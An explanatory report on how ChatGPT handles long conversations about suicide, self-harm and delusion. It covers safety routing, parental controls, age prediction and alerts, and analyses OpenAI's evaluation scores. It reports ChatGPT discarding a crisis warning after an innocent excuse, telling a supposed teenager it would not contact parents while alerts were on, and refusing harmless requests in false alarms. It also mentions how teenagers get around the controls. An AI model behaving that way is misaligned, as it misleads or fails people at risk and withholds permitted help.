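| Test | August version: October card | August version: November card | October version: October card | October version: November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
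| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.943 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 |

The October card reports that the update cut unsafe answers on self-harm intent by almost half, but the November card shows no difference. Comparing scores across the cards can be misleading. GPT-5 Instant's 0.933 in the October card is only 2.6 points below GPT-5-thinking's 0.959 in the November card, but the gap between the two models within the November card is 6.6 points.

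OpenAI warned in October that its new tests might evolve. In December, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added that its evaluations are "subject to some variation" and that scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. The same model's emotional reliance score rose by more than that, from 0.507 to 0.688, so OpenAI may have changed the test itself. Comparisons are safest between scores in a single card. Willison complained that OpenAI gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the Production Benchmarks test, which makes such differences hard to interpret.

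### Missed signs and inherited conversations

A safer model helps only with the messages that reach it. If the router detects a share *d* of the messages that show distress, the overall rate of unsafe answers to them is:

overall rate = *d* × rate of the safer model + (1 − *d*) × rate of the original model

Based on the self-harm intent scores in the November card, a router that moved 80% of these messages from the August version of GPT-5 Instant to GPT-5-thinking would reduce unsafe answers from 10.7% to 5.4%. A router that moved half of them would reduce unsafe answers to 7.4%. The real benefit could be smaller, because the messages a router misses are likely to be indirect ones, which are also harder for a model to answer well. OpenAI does not appear to have published the router's detection rate.

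Some cases should be easy to detect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words from the chats of Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI over his delusions. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. But flagging a bad answer after ChatGPT has written it is a different task from detecting the user's distress before it replies.

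Routing each message separately creates another risk. In the exchange that Adam Raine's parents describe, an innocent explanation was enough to undo a crisis referral one message later. A router could fail in the same way if it sent the first message to a reasoning model but classified the second as harmless and returned the conversation to the original model. OpenAI wrote that the router takes the conversation's context into account, which should reduce this risk, but did not explain how much of the earlier conversation it uses.

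Even when routing works, the new model receives the old conversation. If an earlier model has spent hundreds of messages agreeing that a user is under surveillance, the new one has to contradict a long record of ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI's tests come close to this situation, since the GPT-5.1 card describes them as "typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models". So GPT-5-thinking's score of 0.466 on mental health suggests that handing a delusional conversation to a reasoning model often fails.

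This result is less hopeful than that of the arithmetic experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which mistakes in the history did not affect reasoning models. A wrong total is easy to recalculate, but a reasoning model that accepts a user's delusion can reason carefully from a false premise. The October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.944 on the same test, so an inherited history does not make failure inevitable. Targeted training seems to have mattered more than the ability to reason at length.

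### False alarms and users' objections

Many paying users were angry when they noticed the switches. Nield wrote in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, a report for the technology site TechRadar, that users could not turn routing off and that it wasn't very clear when a switch had happened. ChatGPT will name the model when asked, but this is of limited use to someone who does not know to ask. One user complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their tolerance for risk.

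Some users also reported false alarms. A subscriber described being moved to a more limited model that would not comment on their appearance in a photograph, in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*. The user suspected a bug, although OpenAI's support staff had attributed the switch to the safety test.

False alarms are hard to avoid because messages that show distress are rare. By OpenAI's estimates, a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in a thousand would produce more false alerts than correct alerts. OpenAI wrote in October that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

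However, the router may have been working as intended when it made some of the unwanted switches. Turley's wider trigger covers emotional messages, and a message about a painful break-up is emotional even if the writer is in no danger. The German technology site heise noted in *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to cause a switch.

The change of tone was itself a problem. The Decoder reported that many users found GPT-5 colder or more distant than GPT-4o, and that some compared the newer models to a therapist trying too hard to keep an emotional distance. Neurodivergent users who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts reported overcautious reactions to neutral statements and more frequent loss of context. Someone in despair could take a sudden shift in manner as a rejection, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid by keeping ChatGPT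 in the conversation. Users might also hide their feelings to keep the model they like, leaving the router less to detect.

Turley acknowledged the strong reactions but did not offer an opt-out. He compared the safety switches to the way ChatGPT already routed questions that needed more thought. He said the aim was for answers to follow the Model Spec. TechCrunch's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that many experts and users had welcomed the safety features, and that OpenAI had given itself 120 days to improve them.

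### Routing since December 2025

OpenAI soon withdrew the router from most of its users. In a release note dated 11 December 2025, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, it announced that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" for people on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. According to The Decoder, this also ended the routing of messages that showed distress for those users. OpenAI justified the change by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better safety scores. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

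The scores mostly support that reasoning. OpenAI reported 0.995 on mental health for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.915 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but Instant scored slightly lower than Thinking on self-harm (0.938 against 0.963) and emotional reliance (0.938 against 0.955). Free users may have lost little, because if the October arrangement was still in place, the router would have sent their messages sent in distress to the fast model anyway.

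Routing became less important for subscribers after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's May 2026 post on sensitive conversations describes further training and safety summaries, and does not mention the router. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries in the background. This model can supply information about earlier danger without taking over the conversation, which avoids the sudden change of tone that routing can cause.

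The line between fast and reasoning models has also blurred. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 introduce GPT-6 Sol for paying users' ordinary chats and GPT-6 Luna for free users' chats. GPT-6 can begin an answer while it is still reasoning. The announcement does not mention safety routing, and OpenAI does not appear to have said whether distressed messages from paying users still go to a different model.

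## What do parental controls and age checks protect against?

OpenAI's parental controls, age checks and alerts mostly restrict what teenagers can do in ChatGPT and, at best, end a dangerous conversation early or notify someone who can help. Retraining and routing change the answers people in distress receive, but the controls, checks and alerts do not make the model's answers steadier over a long chat. Outside tests in 2026 also found that alerts to parents often did not arrive.

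### Linked accounts

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent or teenager sends an invitation to link accounts, and the controls begin when the other accepts. Linking the accounts adds limits on graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can lift these limits. Parents can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off voice, image generation, memory and the use of chats for training. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

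In its plan of 2 September, OpenAI promised that parents would be able to disable both memory and chat history. The launch post and the help page from late November 2026 mention only memory.

It is unclear whether turning off memory makes ChatGPT safer, because stored details can make it more agreeable but can also help it recognise a vulnerable user. The setting changes little within a single long chat, because the model still receives the earlier messages. Of these settings, only quiet hours can force a long session to stop.

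### How an alert reaches a parent

When OpenAI's systems detect signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. Reviewing self-harm cases filled a gap, because in August OpenAI had described human review only for threats to other people.

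Parents who receive an alert learn the type of concern and may get a list of support resources, but they do not see the conversation. OpenAI's help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, warns that alerts may not work for the first few hours after linking and are "not real-time monitoring". Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the most detailed outside test, reports that OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour.

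At launch, OpenAI was still deciding when to contact the police or emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. On its 2026 help page, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves if someone may be in immediate danger.

OpenAI has since widened the alerts. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity, according to an update in OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), the German edition of the launch post. In August it added alerts for disordered eating. ChatGPT can now also end a conversation over a serious concern about violence to others, and OpenAI is gradually introducing alerts for these cases. The help page describes no equivalent for self-harm, and OpenAI's 2025 rules barred ChatGPT from quitting those conversations.

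The Raines allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. This is wrong about the design, which had included such alerts since the launch three weeks earlier, but it is closer to what testers experienced a year later.

### Tests of the alerts

In October 2025, shortly after the controls launched, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. It tested the product again between July and September 2026. Midway through, on 18 August, OpenAI launched a version for users aged 13 to 17, which *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as having stronger default protections.

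For the main test of the alerts, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent. They posed as teenagers in crisis and explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in sessions of up to an hour. They also received some alerts in wider testing, on accounts they had used for weeks.

| Linked accounts | Use | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | One session each, from under five minutes to an hour | None |
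| One account, before 18 August | 990 prompts over several weeks | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| One account, after 18 August | 450 prompts | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, so the delay cannot explain every missing alert. But the testers did not say how many had passed three hours, and only two accounts produced any alerts. The evidence that alerts failed on new accounts is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they failed.

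If a user's history does affect whether alerts are sent, alerts are most likely for people who have talked to ChatGPT about a crisis for weeks. These users are also the most exposed to the weakness OpenAI admitted. Alerts would be least likely when a user first discloses a crisis, which is when OpenAI considers the model's own safeguards most reliable. Alerts and safeguards could therefore complement each other, but only if alerts arrived quickly. A three-day delay is far too long. A parent who misses the first alert may also not get another, since OpenAI did not repeat either of the two alerts it sent after 18 August, even though the testers kept discussing the same subjects.

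The alerts also did not include the time of the conversation, which makes them harder to act on. By comparison, Common Sense Media had found that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. On one linked account, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, even though alerts were on.

Break reminders are the feature most directly connected to conversation length. OpenAI planned to show them to teenagers more often, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). In nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw two reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders therefore seem to depend on the length of a single chat, which fits the weakness OpenAI described but means that a teenager who spends all evening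 in a series of shorter chats would not see them.

The answers also changed around the time of the launch. The testers used 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound. Common Sense Media acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the model between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not have caused the shift.

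One exchange resembled the failure the Raines describe, in which ChatGPT discounted a warning after the user gave an innocent explanation. A tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but it still recommended talking to an adult.

### How many families use the controls?

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many parents have linked accounts. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published the day the product launched, lists this number among the open questions, along with how quickly alerts arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

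Uptake matters because both steps have to succeed:

crises that reach a parent = share of teenagers in crisis with linked accounts × share of their crises that lead to an alert

If 20% of these teenagers had linked accounts and OpenAI sent alerts in 70% of their crises, the alerts would reach the parents of only 14%. Even perfect detection would raise that to 20%.

Experience with social media suggests that few families may use the controls. Torney and Radesky wrote that parental controls on social media fail to help most families because people do not understand or adopt them. The psychologist Johanna Löchner said in DW's *OpenAI under fire* (2025) that many parents lack the capacity or digital skills to supervise their children's use of chatbots.

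### Age prediction

Teenagers can avoid these protections by registering as adults, so OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that some users were already receiving emails in November 2025 about being moved to a restricted version. The full rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the age-prediction model uses how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. It can also use the topics of their conversations. If OpenAI is unsure of the person's age or has incomplete information, it applies the restrictions for under-18s. These include limits on depictions of self-harm, but parents receive alerts only if they link an account to the teenager's.

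An adult placed there by mistake can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

Age checks make errors in both directions. In January, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version. OpenAI can also reclassify an account later, even if its owner has long used the adult version. In November 2026, a fault in the mobile apps showed the age verification option to people who could not use it.

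Common Sense Media found the opposite error. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts on middle school, puberty and needing lifts from parents. ChatGPT acknowledged in its answers that a user was 13, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns of use. But OpenAI had promised to use the safer version when its information was incomplete, as it clearly is for a new account. OpenAI does not appear to have published the system's error rates, so the tests show that it can miss a child but not how often it does. Treating more uncertain cases as minors would catch more teenagers but also misclassify more adults.

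OpenAI has another reason to separate teenagers from adults. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content when it rolled out the system. If OpenAI loosens the rules for adults, a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult could have fewer protections than before.

### Trusted contacts

In May 2026 OpenAI extended alerts to cover adult users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), users can choose one adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept within a week.

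If OpenAI's systems detect a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short notice with no chat details. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.

The warning gives users a chance to ask for help themselves. It could also lead some to stop talking or remove their contact, which they can do at any time. Adults must set the feature up in advance, so people who are already isolated may be the least likely to have it. The feature also covers only self-harm, so it would do little for someone drawn into a delusion, as Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin allege they were, unless self-harm also came up.

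### Ways around the controls

The Raines cite a Washington Post investigation in which a reporter bypassed the parental controls "in a matter of minutes", but they do not explain how. Experts told Consumer Reports that teenagers could open a second account, use ChatGPT without logging in, or word their requests cleverly. Logging out removes the parental alerts but not every safeguard, since OpenAI said in August 2025 that its automatic blocks were stronger for logged-out users.

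In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, a report for the Family Online Safety Institute, Zhu found gaps in age checks, delays in enforcing settings and exposure to risky content on a simulated teenager's account. The evaluation dates from November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), so it does not cover the newer version for teenagers. Some of the gaps may remain. In 2026 Common Sense Media's testers could still get around quiet hours by changing the time zone on their device, and OpenAI warns on its help page that some settings changes apply only to new conversations.

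OpenAI conceded at launch that its protections are "not foolproof" and that people can deliberately get around them. It recommended that parents also talk to their children about using AI. The Raines call the controls "cosmetic" and argue that optional tools shift responsibility from OpenAI to families. This criticism is fair for the alerts, which require a parent to act first, but applies less to age prediction, which works without a parent's involvement.

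### Privacy

Alerts require OpenAI's reviewers to look into very private situations, and can reveal something a teenager deliberately kept from a parent. Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* called this a tricky balance between safety and privacy. To protect privacy, OpenAI sends parents very little information. It also accepts some false alarms because it thinks alerting a parent unnecessarily is better than staying silent.

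Contacting a parent can be dangerous if the parent is abusive. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father. OpenAI did not explain in its launch post how reviewers would handle such a case.

Adults may have to hand over a photograph or ID if a model misjudges their age. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that OpenAI admitted this was a "privacy compromise for adults" but considered it worthwhile. Teenagers don't get much extra privacy in return. OpenAI uses their chats for training by default, and memory is also on by default in most regions. OpenAI says it does not show ads to accounts it identifies as under 18, but Common Sense Media found no such commitment in its legal documents.

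### Hearings, inquiries and laws

OpenAI introduced parental controls and age checks under political pressure. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into possible harms to children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions, AP (2025) reported. Altman announced the plan to estimate users' ages hours before a Senate hearing on chatbots that month, according to Olson (2025). OpenAI also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware on the parental controls. Neither the inquiry nor the hearing created new duties for the company.

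California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, so it could cover a general-purpose product like ChatGPT.

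The three-hour rule limits the length of a session only if the user follows the reminder, and it sets no standard for how well the safeguards must work in the third hour. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

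## How reliable is ChatGPT in long conversations now?

ChatGPT probably handles long conversations about suicide more safely than it did in August 2025, but progress has been uneven. In OpenAI's tests with simulated users, an update in June 2026 cut the share of unsafe answers about self-harm to about 3%, but the share rose back to about 10% with the model that replaced it that August. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so the rates in everyday use should be much lower. The scores are averages over whole conversations, so they don't show whether the answers get worse towards the end.

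### The 95% claim of October 2025

OpenAI first published a figure for the problem in a post on 27 October 2025, two months after admitting it. The company wrote that it had created a new set of challenging long conversations, based on real situations and selected because models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations".

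According to the chart's caption, the test used long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The 3 October version of GPT-5 Instant was safer than an earlier model, and its safety "holds up better over long conversations". This is a relative improvement, so its safety may still weaken somewhat as conversations get longer. The test is also narrow, since someone losing hope may never ask for instructions.

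OpenAI does not state in the post how many conversations the set contains, how long they are or what the 95% is a percentage of. The last omission matters most. If 5% of answers were unsafe, independently of one another, about 64% of conversations with 20 answers would contain at least one unsafe answer, compared with 5% of conversations if the figure refers to whole conversations.

The 95% could also be the share of long conversations that ended with a safe answer, whatever the model wrote before that. This would be the case if OpenAI used the same method here as in its standard tests, which grade only the last answer in a conversation, according to its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026).

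Other results from the same day make the figure harder to interpret. On requests for self-harm instructions in the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI gave the same model a score of 0.890, and 0.943 in its November card. The model did better on the long conversations, even though they were chosen for their likelihood of failure and so should have been at least as hard. They may have been easier, or "reliability" may be a looser standard than not_unsafe.

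The 95% score was evidence about one kind of request, but a weak basis for general claims about long conversations. To judge the effect of length, a reader would also need the model's score on the same requests early in a chat.

### Simulated users that react

OpenAI's older tests replay a fixed history, so they can't show whether a model's own answers would have led the conversation somewhere dangerous.

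Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI introduced what it calls dynamic multi-turn evaluations. In these tests, a simulated user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so two models that start from the same situation can end up in very different conversations. OpenAI describes the simulated users as realistic but adversarial. The tests cover self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health.

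If a simulated user writes that nobody would miss them, the next message in a fixed test is the same whether the model asks about their safety or changes the subject. In a dynamic test, the model has to deal with the effects of its own reply. A caring question might lead the user to disclose a plan, and an evasive answer might lead them to press for something dangerous.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that one bad reply can make the next ones worse. A test that grades one answer to a fixed conversation history would also miss this effect.

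Fixed histories still have one advantage, because every model faces the same messages. In a dynamic test, a model that calms the user early will receive fewer dangerous messages later. Calming the user is a good quality in a chatbot, but the score then reflects both how well the model answers and how difficult its earlier replies made the conversation. The effect of length is also harder to isolate, since late messages differ from early ones in content as well as position.

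OpenAI changed the scoring too. It now grades every answer in the simulated conversation and reports the share that break no policy. This makes the unit of measurement clear, which the October claim did not, but an average doesn't show where in the conversation the failures occur. For example, two models might each write 20 answers per conversation. The first has a 5% chance of giving an unsafe answer at every turn. The second gives no unsafe answers in the first 15 turns, then gives them 20% of the time in the last five. Both would score 0.95, although only the second model's safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on.

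OpenAI uses a stricter rule for jailbreaks. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a given number of attacks. The equivalent for people in distress would be the share of conversations in which every answer was safe. That figure would be more useful to a worried parent than an average over messages, and OpenAI must already have the grades to calculate it.

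OpenAI does not report how many simulated conversations it ran or how many turns each had. It calls them "extended", which could mean ten turns or two hundred.

### Scores from March to September 2026

OpenAI has repeated the dynamic tests with new models. The self-harm scores below come from the GPT-5.3 card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update.

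| Card | Earlier models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March | GPT-5.1 Instant 0.845, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.920 | GPT-5.3 Instant 0.911 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March | GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.904, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.955 | GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.2 Instant 0.976, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.924 | GPT-5.5 Instant 0.913 |
| GPT-5.6, July | GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.977, GPT-5.5 Thinking 0.868 | GPT-5.6 Sol 0.856, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.905 |
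| GPT-5.6, August | GPT-5.5 Instant 0.839, its June update 0.967 | GPT-5.6 Sol 0.901, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.911 |

Newer models were often no safer than the ones they replaced. GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on the dynamic self-harm test and on the Production Benchmarks, where the score fell from 0.923 to 0.895. OpenAI acknowledged both declines and released the model. Two days later it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, which beat its predecessors on all three subjects.

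The clearest setback came in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the self-harm test, Sol gave unsafe answers 9.9% of the time, up from 3.3% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant. It tested the models at their lowest reasoning setting, which it said reflects the vast majority of use.

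Scores on the other two subjects were mostly higher. The exception was GPT-5.5 Thinking, which scored 0.820 on mental health in the July card, meaning that nearly one in five of its answers broke OpenAI's policy. The earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.985, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.991.

OpenAI runs these safety tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, so some of the unsafe answers would never have reached a user.

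The five rows also do not form a single trend, because the same model's score can change from card to card, as happened in 2025. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 in its own card, 0.924 in May and 0.816 in August. On those figures, its share of unsafe answers more than doubled between May and August, most likely because the test became harder or the grading stricter.

Even comparisons within a single card may be unreliable. In the July card, all nine dynamic scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking match those OpenAI published in March, so OpenAI may have copied the old results instead of rerunning the tests. If so, and if the tests had become harder in the meantime, that would explain part of the apparent fall from 0.977 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

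In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three subjects. But Sol had the lowest self-harm score of the seven models in its July card, so Astra could be much safer than Sol on that subject and still less safe than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Most everyday chats also now use GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna rather than Astra. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October updates for both. Models change so often that a reliability score can be out of date within weeks.

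### What happens in live use

When its tests showed a decline, OpenAI looked at how the new model behaved in trials with real users. In March, May and August 2026, it reported that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm in these trials. Each time, it promised to investigate why the test and trial results differed.

The trials are reassuring about ordinary use, but they may be too small to detect a change in long conversations about suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, show signs of suicidal thoughts. If 1% of the answers to those messages were unsafe, a trial of a million messages would include five unsafe answers. Doubling the risk would raise that to ten, a difference that chance could hide. Only some of those messages would come late in a long conversation, so the relevant numbers are even smaller. OpenAI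 did not give the size of the trials in these cards.

The GPT-5.4 system card reports a test that is closer to real use. OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 Thinking traffic, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final answer to each. After labelling the answers automatically, the company estimated that 99.9973% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers would comply with OpenAI's self-harm policy, compared with 99.9964% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

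Only 0.0027% of all ChatGPT's answers were unsafe, but nearly all of the conversations counted have nothing to do with self-harm. If all the unsafe answers were replies to the 0.05% of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts, about 5% of the replies to those messages would be unsafe. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different periods and use different definitions. False alarms by the automatic grader could also account for many of the failures. Still, the calculation shows how a model can be safe 99.997% of the time overall and fail a noticeable share of the people at risk.

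OpenAI used a similar method in July to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would compare with GPT-5.5. It predicted no significant change in unsafe answers about self-harm, and a fall in unsafe answers about mental health from about 0.03% to 0.02% of the total. The dynamic tests also showed almost no change on self-harm and a large improvement on mental health. This is some evidence that conversations with simulated users predict at least the direction of change in real ones.

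Because real conversations vary in length, OpenAI could sort these results by number of turns to see whether unsafe answers become more common in long chats. It published no such breakdown in either card.

### The May 2026 update

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced changes aimed at danger that becomes clear only gradually. For the first, which applies within a single conversation, OpenAI worked with mental health experts to revise its policies and training so that ChatGPT would detect warning signs that build up over many messages and consider them when interpreting later requests. The model is supposed to refuse the dangerous part of a request, calm the situation and guide the user towards support. It should still help as before in harmless conversations.

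The second change is the safety summary, a note that carries earlier signs of danger into later chats. ChatGPT uses it only if a later chat raises a serious safety concern, and OpenAI trained the model to handle this information carefully.

The summaries are separate from ChatGPT's general memory, so they could avoid the sycophancy that Jain and colleagues saw with memory profiles. A note that a user recently disclosed suicidal thoughts gives the model a reason for caution without revealing which opinions the user would like to hear.

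Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries only "for a limited time", but it does not say how long or whether users can read or correct them. The update covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would do little for a person whose delusions grow over weeks unless one of those dangers also appeared.

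OpenAI had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone who is fine as a risk, or could understate a real danger. The ratings cover only summaries that were written, so they don't show how often the system fails to write one for a person who needs it, which may be the more serious error.

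In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests the extra caution has little downside for most people, although an average could hide irritation among the few whose conversations trigger a summary.

### What a 50% improvement could mean

OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe-response performance "improved by 50%". Across separate conversations, it improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. For harm to others, the gains were 16% in single conversations and 52% across separate ones. OpenAI did not say which model produced the single-conversation results or how long the conversations were. It also did not report how often ChatGPT answered safely before or after the update,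 so readers cannot tell how safe it had become.

The highest possible earlier share of safe answers depends on what OpenAI meant by 50%. If the share rose by 50% in relative terms, it was at most 67% before, because the new share would be 1.5 times the old one and cannot exceed 100%. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it was at most 50% before. If OpenAI instead meant that unsafe answers fell by half, any earlier share is possible.

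| Meaning of the gain | Highest earlier share of safe answers if the gain is 50% | If the gain is 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative rise in safe answers | 67% | 72% |
| Rise in percentage points | 50% | 61% |
| Relative fall in unsafe answers | no limit | no limit |

The most natural reading is a relative rise, because OpenAI says the tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. If so, the model fell short in at least a third of the hard cases before the update. Its results afterwards could be good or poor, since a model that began at 60% would reach 90%, while one that began at 40% would reach only 60%.

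This figure seems to conflict with the earlier claim of over 95% reliability, probably because the two come from quite different tests. If they described the same test, the new figure could only mean a fall in unsafe answers, for example from 5% to 2.5%. The October conversations contained requests for instructions, while the May ones depended on requests that look harmless unless the model remembers what came before. A model could refuse almost every explicit request and still miss many whose danger is clear only from earlier messages.

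The standard may have changed as well, since the "intended safe response" might require recognising the danger and pointing the user towards help. OpenAI had also replaced its default model several times since October, and the later models were not always safer. Both claims can therefore be true, in which case ChatGPT was still performing badly on one important kind of long conversation more than six months after OpenAI reported 95%.

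The hotline example in the original admission could be either kind, since OpenAI did not specify what the user requests many messages later. The Raines allege that ChatGPT accepted an innocent explanation after a crisis referral, which is closer to the second kind.

The improvement is hard to see in OpenAI's broader tests. In its May card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognise subtle warning signs in long conversations. Yet the model scored 0.913 in the dynamic self-harm test, about the same as its predecessor's 0.924. In the August card, a later May version scored 0.852, compared with 0.839 for the original. The score then jumped to 0.967 with the June update.

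OpenAI does not say in the August card whether the May version includes the changes announced on 14 May. If it does, the training helped much more in the tests OpenAI designed for the purpose than in simulated conversations generally. The dynamic tests may contain few of the ambiguous requests that the update targets. They also cannot measure the benefit of safety summaries, which depend on what a user wrote in an earlier chat.

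OpenAI returned to this kind of danger when it tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, but the conversation as a whole can. It ran the same tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations and appears to build on the safety summaries, and reported significant gains on every set. Of all OpenAI's tests, these come closest to testing whether the model remembers an earlier warning sign, though the description does not give the number of messages between the sign and the request.

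### Outside tests

Outside researchers have tested ChatGPT's models in many conversations with real or simulated people in distress, but few have measured how a conversation's length affects the responses. Common Sense Media's testers, for example, did not compare early answers with late ones.

Telos, a company that evaluates AI models, tested two small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. It used 58 single prompts on subjects including mental health and manipulation, then eight scripted multi-turn conversations. Eight conversations are too few to estimate a failure rate. Comparing the two parts would not isolate the effect of length either, because the scripted conversations also differ from the single prompts in content. Unlike OpenAI's simulated users, the scripts don't adapt to the model's answers.

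Moore, Mock and colleagues varied conversation length directly. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the shorter history and 41.1% with the longer one. In OpenAI's dynamic test, GPT-5.4 Thinking had given unsafe answers only 2.3% of the time.

The gap exists partly because OpenAI counts an answer as unsafe if it contains disallowed content, while Moore and colleagues counted every answer that did not discourage self-harm. Moore and colleagues also used different material, taking passages from real, harmful chats in which other models had written the earlier answers.

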